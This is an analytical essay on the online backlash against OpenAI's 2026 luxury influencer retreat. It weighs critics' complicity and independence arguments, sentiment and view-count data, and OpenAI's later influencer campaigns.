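Carmen Vicente, who posts videos as @carmscrolls, thinks this kind of trouble comes with the job. She uses the term "influencer cliff" for the point when influencers have to apologise to fans who believe they have sold out. Influencers need to grow, and a larger following brings them better offers, but it also means more people may be disappointed when they accept one. Vicente concluded that influencers' careers "leave little room for anything but selling out".

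The idea helps explain why influencers keep getting into the same trouble, but the size of a following can't be the whole explanation. The guests SAN profiled had only mid-sized followings. Alix Earle had millions of followers when she went on Tarte's trip and seems to have come through it well. Her followers probably expected her to promote make-up, whereas some people who followed OpenAI's guests for career advice hadn't expected them to go on holiday with an AI company.

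Some people avoid the cliff by turning down most offers. Passionfruit's *The Cost of a Free Trip* is by someone who rarely accepts brand gifts and usually posts about misogyny and fascism, so a post about moisturiser would seem out of place. But the writer also claims to be "not really an influencer", which somewhat supports Vicente's argument.

### Support for the rest of OpenAI's business

The complaint about complicity would apply even to a guest whose opinions hadn't changed at all:

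1. OpenAI's business does serious harm, for example through its data centres or its work for the military.
2. Cheerful posts make the public friendlier to the whole company, which makes it easier for OpenAI to carry on.
3. The guests made such posts after accepting a holiday that they could easily have declined.
4. They therefore share some of the responsibility for the harm.

Charlee Remitz and Meredith Lynch both made versions of this argument. Remitz thought it immoral to go on the trip "when people like me spent all June doing unpaid labor" to get data centres restricted. Part of her complaint is that it was unfair for the guests to enjoy OpenAI's hospitality while other people worked unpaid to limit the company's effects. Lynch said the guests were profiting "at the expense of communities" that have to live with data centres.

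Lynch told Inc., in remarks quoted by The Week, that a dinner for Claude didn't give her the same reaction as a luxury resort. She thought OpenAI was using "aesthetically beautiful content creation" to sanitise a technology that was getting a lot of pushback. Claude also runs in data centres, so if she objected to all help for AI companies, the dinner should have bothered her just as much. Her argument depends mainly on the second premise, that attractive pictures make people forget about the harm.

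Muse by Clios made a similar point about Shein's factory tour, where influencers served as proof that the company was fine. According to 凤凰网, other critics complained that OpenAI's guests had promoted AI without discussing worries about its effect on the environment.

Quartz reported that commenters had mentioned OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and The Week, citing TechCrunch, listed it among the reasons for the anger. But none of the critics named in the press seems to have based their argument on it. Grace McCarrick complained about people online "screaming about water usage and wildlife and (curiously) fascism", which suggests that some of her critics had political as well as environmental objections.

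In late February 2026, OpenAI had also announced a new deal to deploy its AI systems across the military, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Confronted At Oscars Party Over Pentagon Deal*. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted access to its AI. The reaction against OpenAI was so strong that Anthropic's Claude replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's retreat drew more anger than Anthropic's dinner partly because people disliked OpenAI, though Lynch gave a different reason.

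A video filmed in a cabin is very unlikely to affect what the Pentagon buys, but it could slightly affect what the public will put up with. In February, people who disliked the military deal could punish OpenAI by switching to Claude, and an influencer who makes OpenAI more likeable leaves people a little less likely to do that. Each guest's effect must have been tiny, given how few people watched the posts. The complicity argument therefore supports mild criticism of the guests much better than it supports Lynch's description of their participation as "deeply disgusting".

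Showing followers how to make a brochure recommends a product, but McCarrick's recap went further by praising the people at the retreat, who she said "like to learn and think". She may have meant the other guests as well as OpenAI's staff. But followers who concluded that thoughtful people run OpenAI might also trust it more with military work, which the video did not explain.

### A guest who pays and a guest who criticises

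A hypothetical influencer who pays for her own cabin at Wildflower Farms, joins the classes and posts a glowing review of ChatGPT Work has no gift to repay. The complaint about independence mostly disappears, although she may still hope to stay on good terms with OpenAI's staff. The complaint about complicity remains, and her praise may even help OpenAI more than a guest's would, because viewers will find it more convincing and OpenAI hasn't had to pay for her room.

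The other influencer accepts the free trip and publishes a critical video. She explains who paid, shows ChatGPT Work getting a budget wrong, and reports how OpenAI's staff answered a question about the Ohio data centre. Her followers now have good evidence that the gift didn't buy her judgement, though they can't know whether she would have been harsher without it. It is hard to call her complicit, since she used the trip to inform the public about OpenAI's faults.

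Lynch's complaint doesn't apply to this second influencer, who hasn't sanitised anything. Remitz's complaint does apply if taking perks from an AI company is unethical in itself. That seems too strict, because the stay costs OpenAI money and the company benefits only from what the guest later does or says. A defender of Remitz could reply that refusing all perks is safer than trusting every guest to be brave, which is why some newsrooms turn down free travel. That rule is sensible for a profession, but it is a weaker reason to condemn a particular guest who took the trip and did no harm.

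The real guests whose posts reporters quoted took the trip and praised it, so both complaints apply to them to some degree.

### What the guests went to learn

McCarrick's main defence was that she wanted to hear from the people "at the helm" of a "vast sweeping change". She also said she was excited about the opportunities AI offers "to our species". Lieu said she was moving with change. These remarks are not specifically about AI's future role in making content, which both women do for a living.

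Another creator, Hatcher, made that argument more fully as a panellist at a different OpenAI event, a session at the Martha's Vineyard African American Film Festival. He told Black Enterprise that AI agents and automation let a business owner "operate like you're a much larger organization". He urged Black creators to learn to use AI so that they wouldn't be left behind.

The case for going to learn is better than the jokes suggested. AI was already changing the work of people who follow career advisers, and an adviser who has never used ChatGPT Work is badly placed to recommend it or warn against it. (Kenya Freeman, one of Shein's guests, gave TIME a similar reason for her trip.)

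Lieu's version is good career advice but a poor answer to a moral objection. Her followers may have to use AI at work whether or not they approve of it, so they may benefit from what she learns. But a change that is coming can still be harmful, and Remitz was trying to influence this one by getting data centres regulated.

The retreat offered classes, but an influencer could presumably have learned to use ChatGPT Work at home. She couldn't have talked with OpenAI's staff without going, so McCarrick's argument about access depends on whom she met and what they told her.

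The press accounts don't identify the staff who attended. In her bath video McCarrick mentioned "being in the room with people who work on this product", but those people may not be the ones in charge. An engineer who works on ChatGPT Work could explain why it makes mistakes but would probably have no say over the Ohio lease or the Pentagon contract.

Few of the guests' posts in the first few days were about the product, so their followers got little of the teaching. OpenAI said it valued creators who "ask tough questions", but it gave no example, and no press account describes a guest who reported asking one or who pointed out a limit of ChatGPT Work. Guests may have asked hard questions in class, or in posts that nobody quoted. A question asked in private could have taught the guest something, but her followers would benefit only if she shared the answer.

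If McCarrick went on to post the practical tips she had promised, her followers got more from the trip than the first posts suggest.

The guests probably did want to learn, which is a good answer to people who thought they cared only about a free holiday. It doesn't answer the complaint about independence, because someone who goes to learn can still come back grateful to OpenAI. It answers the complaint about complicity only if what followers learned was worth more than the help OpenAI got from the posts, and the first posts fell short of that.

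### Smartphones, Amazon and factory-made clothes

McCarrick also accused her critics of hypocrisy. She wrote on LinkedIn that every commenter was on a smartphone, that most used Amazon, and that most wore clothes made in factories with poor working conditions "if not child labor". She couldn't have known this about each commenter, but the generalisation is probably close to the truth.

Philosophers call this kind of reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It can't show that a criticism is false. A smoker who warns that smoking causes cancer is still right, and a data centre uses the same water whether or not the person complaining about it owns an iPhone.

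Inconsistency weakens a criticism that relies on a principle the critic won't apply to herself. A rule against benefiting from any company that does harm would forbid smartphones, Amazon and many clothes. A commenter who doesn't accept that needs a narrower rule. Inconsistency can also take away a critic's standing to blame someone, whether or not the blame is correct. An influencer who had taken Amazon's money to promote it would be in a poor position to scold McCarrick, even if someone who hadn't could fairly make the same criticism.

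A narrower rule, however, could be that people shouldn't help advertise a company that does serious harm when they can easily refuse. Most commenters with smartphones follow that rule. They need a phone for work or to keep in touch with their families, and owning one doesn't involve persuading thousands of other people to buy it. The influencers didn't need to spend two nights in a cabin. McCarrick's reply therefore has some force against commenters who objected to any dealings with OpenAI, but not much against Lynch or Remitz, unless they had promoted similar companies themselves. The press accounts mention no such deals.

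The reply would also excuse almost anything. People who live beside data centres own phones too, and it would be absurd to say they therefore can't object to the noise.

Sam Ogborn, a content creator and marketing strategist, made a milder version of the point to Axios. Ogborn said that it was easy to call oneself anti-AI without recognising that AI is "embedded now in every part of our lives". This is a good reason not to demand complete abstention, but we can still ask how much a person helps an AI company and how easily she could stop. Ogborn also thought that everyone has to decide individually where the moral line is. People do have to decide, but they can still give each other reasons, as the better critics of the retreat did.

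### Why individuals drew so much of the anger

OpenAI chose the resort and the guests, but much of the abuse targeted the guests. The commentator Andrew Yeung did blame the company, which he thought had alienated the audience it most needed to win over. CARMA found that critics cared less about the retreat's activities than about OpenAI's choice of influencers and what the partnerships represented.

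The Next Web described the guests as "the nearest target", which is probably the main reason viewers directed their anger at them. The guests had posted under their own names and faces, where viewers could comment, and some of them replied. OpenAI issued a prepared statement. An angry viewer had a fair chance of an answer from Lieu and almost none from Sam Altman. Someone did confront Altman about the Pentagon deal at an Oscars party, but few people have that kind of access to him.

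ContentGrip's *OpenAI influencer trip tests the limits of AI brand trust* argues that an influencer inherits her sponsor's "unresolved reputation". When McCarrick and Lieu defended themselves, they also had to explain why OpenAI was a respectable company to visit. They were poorly prepared to do this because they had no special knowledge of its power supply or military contracts.

The same thing had happened to Shein's guests. Chapman wrote in *A Complete Breakdown Of The SHEIN Influencer Trip Drama On Your FYP* that the influencers, and not necessarily the brand, were bearing the brunt of the backlash because people thought they had misrepresented the trip. Few people doubted that OpenAI's cabins were nice, so its guests mostly faced a different accusation.

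### Women, men and Black influencers

McCarrick said that women were getting most of the criticism although men outnumbered them on the trip. Maclang thought that most of the guests were women, and said that their audiences were mostly female too.

Most of the guests whose posts drew press attention were women, but this only weakly supports Maclang's claim. If women got most of the abuse, reporters covering it would have quoted mostly women even if most guests were men.

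The few individual cases fit McCarrick's account but do not prove it. The man who covers AI tools received mostly positive comments, while McCarrick and Lieu did not. But his followers were presumably already interested in AI, and a commenter accused him of deleting criticism. A fair test would compare men and women with similar subjects and audiences, and include any comments they had deleted.

Maclang also cites a Pew finding that women generally view AI more negatively than men do. If female influencers have mostly female followers, they would tend to get more criticism for promoting AI even if nobody judged them more harshly for being women. This could explain what McCarrick noticed, but it doesn't rule out sexism, especially in comments from strangers. It also explains disagreement better than abuse. Freeman told TIME that the women on Shein's trip had received death threats, and a low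 opinion of the sponsor doesn't excuse those.

There is less evidence on race. PULSE's *Influencers draw backlash for attending OpenAI’s first luxury trip* (2026), an automated news digest, lists a headline from TheGrio, a news site aimed at Black Americans, about an OpenAI event with Black influencers. The headline mentions questions of "representation and responsibility". PULSE lists it as the same age as the first reports on the retreat and groups them as one story.

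However, PULSE writes its summaries from headlines alone, and TheGrio's headline doesn't mention a retreat or a resort. OpenAI has held other events with Black creators, including the film festival session. That session apparently took place in 2025, because Hatcher spoke there of "leading into 2026". The timing makes the retreat the more likely subject of TheGrio's story, but that isn't enough to conclude that Black guests at Wildflower Farms drew more criticism than others, or a different kind.

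The question of responsibility would be reasonable at either event. The NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, campaigns against the harms of AI data centres. One of its examples is a technology park proposed for Prince George's County, Maryland, where most residents are Black. The park could use up to 820 megawatts. People in the county might make Remitz's complaint to a Black influencer who promoted AI. Hatcher would presumably answer that Black creators who stay away will fall behind, and if OpenAI had invited none of them, people could fairly have complained about that too.

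## How large the backlash was and what it changed

Nearly every news report called the reaction to OpenAI's retreat a backlash, but few tried to measure it. Possible measures include the number of people who objected, the share of posts about the retreat that were critical, the number of views the criticism received, and what the guests and OpenAI did differently afterwards. These measures can easily disagree. For example, one popular video may persuade a company to cancel an event when a thousand angry comments would not.

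Nobody seems to have counted the people who objected. There is some evidence on the other measures, mostly from marketing firms.

### The share of posts that were critical

CARMA, the media analysis firm that ranked the causes of the criticism, also used software to classify posts about the retreat by sentiment. It found that 59% of conversations were positive, 26.1% negative and 14.9% neutral, according to Marketing-Interactive. CARMA also found that "cancel culture narratives" had less influence than other kinds of criticism, which fits poorly with Taylor Lorenz's description of the guests as targets of an online cancellation.

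Press accounts give a very different impression from CARMA's percentages, but the two don't contradict each other. The Week called the backlash "swift" and described comment sections "flooded" with messages questioning the guests' morals, and Muse by Clios called the reaction "immediate". These words describe how soon the criticism came and how it looked under particular videos. Sataua was closer to CARMA, describing a split between people who thought OpenAI was meeting its community where it was and people who found the trip tone-deaf.

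This may be partly because the guests' own posts counted as positive. If 30 guests each posted three times, they alone would account for 90 positive posts. CARMA may also have collected posts but not their comments, in which case it missed most of what reporters quoted.

Sarcasm is another possible source of error. One reply on X, which SAN copied before the original post disappeared, began with "amazing" and ended "totally cool and not evil at all!!" The reply is hostile, but a program that relies on individual words might count it as praise. Still, about 28% of the posts CARMA marked as positive would have to be negative for the two sides to be equal. That would be a high error rate, so sarcasm probably doesn't explain the whole result.

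Marketing-Interactive published the percentages without the number of posts, the dates, the platforms or the languages. It is also unclear whether a "conversation" meant one post or a whole thread, whether reposts counted, and whether anyone checked the software's results by hand. A set of 134 posts, with 79 positive, 35 negative and 20 neutral, would give the same percentages, so the decimal places don't imply a large sample.

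### How many people saw the criticism

Maclang reported that two reaction clips alone had more than 500,000 combined views, while individual guests' posts had hundreds of likes and views in the low thousands. Maclang didn't name the clips or give a source for the figures. The clips may well be those of Meredith Lynch and Charlee Remitz, who both made critical videos, but the other press accounts don't give view counts that would confirm this.

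The figures are plausible, however. In 2023, videos questioning Tarte's trip to Dubai drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to TIME. If the low figures for the guests' posts are right, most of their followers never saw the posts. The five guests SAN profiled had about 1.4 million TikTok and Instagram followers in total, counting people twice if they followed someone on both. For a single post, 3,000 views would equal about 2% of the average follower count for an account in that group.

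Maclang's comparison is a little unfair to the guests because it sets two very popular critical clips against ordinary friendly posts, and plenty of critical videos must also have had few views. But a couple of popular clips can greatly change what people see. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical sample of 134 posts, the smallest plausible size, in which the two clips had 500,000 views between them and every other post had 3,000.

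| Kind of post | Number of posts | Share of posts | Views | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 79 | 59% | 237,000 | 26% |
| Negative, apart from the two clips | 33 | 25% | 99,000 | 11% |
| The two popular clips | 2 | 1% | 500,000 | 56% |
| Neutral | 20 | 15% | 60,000 | 7% |

In this example most of the posts are friendly, but two-thirds of the views go to criticism. With the same assumptions but more than about 500 posts, the positive posts would have more views than the negative ones, even with the two clips included. CARMA's sample size is missing, so nobody can tell whether the critics reached more people than the guests and their defenders did.

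Half a million views is also small compared with OpenAI's more than one billion weekly users, at about one view for every 2,000 users. The view count also doesn't show how many people objected to the retreat, since some who watched the two clips will have disagreed with them or scrolled past.

### The cost of a view

If a guest costs OpenAI $10,000, as Andrew Yeung estimated, and the guest's posts get 5,000 views in total, each view costs $2. The number of views is invented, but it is in line with Maclang's figures.

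The guest's $2 per view is expensive. Build American AI, the industry group that campaigns on legislation, offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Such a video would need only 2,500 views to bring its cost down to $2 per view.

This calculation leaves out any later posts. Grace McCarrick promised to share practical tips after the trip. If a guest made ten more videos with 5,000 views each, the cost would fall to about 18 cents a view.

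It also leaves out advertising. A company can pay to show an influencer's post to far more people, as OpenAI apparently did with Jean Tran's video about Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that in early 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, was earning revenue from such "partnership ads" at a rate of $10 billion a year. If OpenAI spent another $10,000 on one guest's video, at an invented price of one cent a view, the video would get a million more views and the average cost per view would drop to about 2 cents. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with posts from the retreat, and a video with comments joking about selling one's soul would be an odd choice for an ad.

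The bigger problem is that the calculation counts all views equally. A manager who watches a demonstration and buys ChatGPT Work for a whole department could be worth thousands of dollars to OpenAI. A viewer who came to jeer is worth nothing to the company and may have left with a lower opinion of it. The calculation also leaves out the press coverage, which cost OpenAI nothing and was mostly unflattering.

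### Whether it was a "comms disaster"

Yeung's phrase "comms disaster" became the headline of Sataua's article. Sataua introduced him only as a commentator on the creator economy, so readers can't tell whether he had a commercial interest in the public event he suggested instead.

The other experts' interests are clearer. Maclang's article, which called the retreat a "flop", appeared on a site that runs a directory of marketing agencies and ended by pointing readers to the influencer agencies listed there. Hello Partner's *Why OpenAI’s Luxury Retreat Missed the Mark* presents the views of Becky Owen, marketing chief of the influencer marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy. Hello Partner sells sponsorship of a newsletter sent to more than 6,300 influencer marketers. CARMA, whose figures were the most favourable to OpenAI, still advised AI companies to invest in "proactive reputation management",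 which is close to its own business.

All of them gain if companies believe that influencer campaigns work well with expert help and go badly without it. They know the business and may be right, but they also have a reason to explain the trouble as a series of avoidable mistakes.

Some of their advice might not have worked. Maclang suggested that OpenAI could have avoided a bad news cycle by waiting two weeks, which "costs almost nothing", but the retreat would then have ended just before OpenAI announced the Ohio data centre on 17 August. Maclang also proposed taking influencers to that data centre, but there was little to see because OpenAI doesn't expect the first part to open until 2028.

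Hello Partner's *Why OpenAI's Creator Brand Trip Faced Backlash* offers the broader explanation that people follow influencers for "human authenticity" and not to watch them promote AI. This may be true of many followers, but it doesn't fit the guest who covers AI tools, whose mostly friendly audience presumably followed him for his coverage of them.

The available evidence doesn't seem to support calling the retreat a disaster. It was poor publicity, because many people heard of it only through the criticism, and The Week was probably right that it did not help OpenAI's reputation. But it seems to have done less damage than OpenAI's military deal in February, when Futurism reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in the app store. There is no report of a similar switch after the retreat.

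### What happened to the guests

The backlash affected the guests most clearly in the first few days, when at least two posts disappeared and McCarrick and Megan Lieu had to defend themselves. The press does not appear to have reported that any guest lost a sponsor, or to have tracked the guests' audiences beyond early August.

SAN's follower counts from that weekend could serve as a baseline, but a later fall would be hard to interpret. Accounts routinely gain and lose followers, and some people first heard of the guests through the dispute. A 1% loss for McCarrick on TikTok would be about 1,500 followers, whom a popular video could replace. A proper test would compare each guest's growth before and after the trip with that of similar influencers who did not go.

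Lost deals are even harder to trace, because companies rarely announce that they have decided against hiring an influencer, and the influencer may never know. The retreat might have put off sponsors that wanted to avoid arguments about AI, but it might also have made the same guests more attractive to other AI companies. At least one of Shein's guests publicly broke with the company after the 2023 factory tour, but none of OpenAI's guests seems to have done so.

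### OpenAI's payments to influencers

OpenAI had said in its statement that it would continue to value creators, and it kept hiring them. In late September, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reported that the company was expanding its use of influencers. 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026) gave figures that Business Insider had obtained from HypeAuditor, a firm that analyses influencers' accounts. Sponsored Instagram posts with the hashtags "#chatgptpartner" or "#chatgpt_partner" rose from 61 in June to 122 in July and 141 in August.

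The biggest increase therefore came in July, almost entirely before the retreat. The number of posts rose another 16% in August, so the criticism didn't stop the campaign. Growth slowed from 61 extra posts in July to 19 in August, but three months of data are too few to show that OpenAI or the influencers had become more cautious. Influencers might have posted more in July because of a product launch, for example, and a few guests using one of the hashtags could have changed either month's total. The figures also exclude TikTok and any post without the hashtags.

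By September, the influencers' subjects included fitness, travel, shopping, parenting, education and careers, according to 24matins. In one back-to-school campaign, a parent used ChatGPT to help children with maths and showed its study mode and safety tools for teenagers. The Shade Room published a sponsored word puzzle about ChatGPT. It has more than 28 million Instagram followers, about 20 times as many as SAN's five guests combined.

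Posts about a word puzzle or a maths lesson at home are harder to mock than posts from a cabin at a luxury resort. OpenAI may have learned this from the retreat, but it had paid for similarly ordinary posts before. In March its partners were already showing students how to use Codex. One influencer who had worked with OpenAI gave Business Insider a simpler explanation for the campaign. She said her audience already used ChatGPT, so the aim was to make people choose it over other chatbots. OpenAI had also been looking for staff to manage such partnerships on a large scale, which suggests a long-term plan more than a hurried response to criticism of the retreat.

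Maclang wrote in August that OpenAI "reportedly" had a second Summer Club planned for the West Coast, and took this to mean that the company blamed the execution of the first retreat and not the idea. There seems to be no public report that the second event took place or that OpenAI cancelled it. A cancellation would be the best evidence that the criticism changed OpenAI's plans, but the event may have gone ahead quietly, or the original report may have been wrong.

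### Gwyneth Paltrow's dinner

Less than three weeks after the retreat, people objected online to another luxurious gathering connected with OpenAI. *Gwyneth Paltrow Trolls Critics of Sam Altman Dinner* (Bryant, 2026) described a report by the newsletter company Puck that the actress Gwyneth Paltrow would host Altman at her home in the Hamptons later in August for a "private, off-the-record al fresco dinner". Paltrow responded to the objections on 20 August by posting a joke invitation on Instagram. The guest list included Shrek and M3gan, a murderous robot doll from a horror film, and the menu featured "swordfish burritos". Bryant did not report whether the real dinner took place.

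Both disputes involved OpenAI and expensive food, but the dinner wasn't a brand trip. Paltrow would have been the host, and an off-the-record dinner would have produced no cheerful posts about ChatGPT. Her critics therefore can't have shared the complaint about hidden influence on an influencer's advice. They seem to have objected mainly to her associating with Altman.

The stir over the dinner is some evidence that people disliked OpenAI itself, whatever they thought of influencers. The retreat may have made them quicker to notice the dinner, but the anger over the military deal and the generally poor opinion of AI both came earlier. Paltrow also had much less to explain than McCarrick did, and could treat it as a joke, because few people rely on her for advice on which chatbot to buy.

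### Whether other companies changed course

No rival is known to have cancelled or redesigned an event because of OpenAI's retreat. Anthropic already preferred smaller gatherings. Inc. magazine, quoted in The Week, described Anthropic's events as "smaller dinners and pop-ups" with Claude as the ostensible subject. If Anthropic keeps holding dinners, it will be continuing what it already did, and the retreat will at most have discouraged it from trying a resort.

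The AI video company Higgsfield told Axios that it had built an internal dashboard to assess a campaign's risk of backlash before launch. "We don't want to rage bait people for no reason," said Alisher Shariyazdanov, who leads its growth team. Axios published this less than two weeks after the retreat and did not connect the dashboard with it, so Higgsfield was probably worried about backlash before the retreat.

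Some of the industry's other campaigns were much harder for the public to notice. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, found that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked people who warn about AI's dangers. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, although one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

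These campaigns had been running for more than a year, so they can't have been a response to the criticism of the Wildflower Farms retreat. But a company could copy them if it concluded that OpenAI's mistake was being visible as the sponsor. Lieu named OpenAI as her host in her first video, so viewers who disliked the company knew whom she was promoting, whereas readers of an unlabelled post on X don't know which sponsor to blame.
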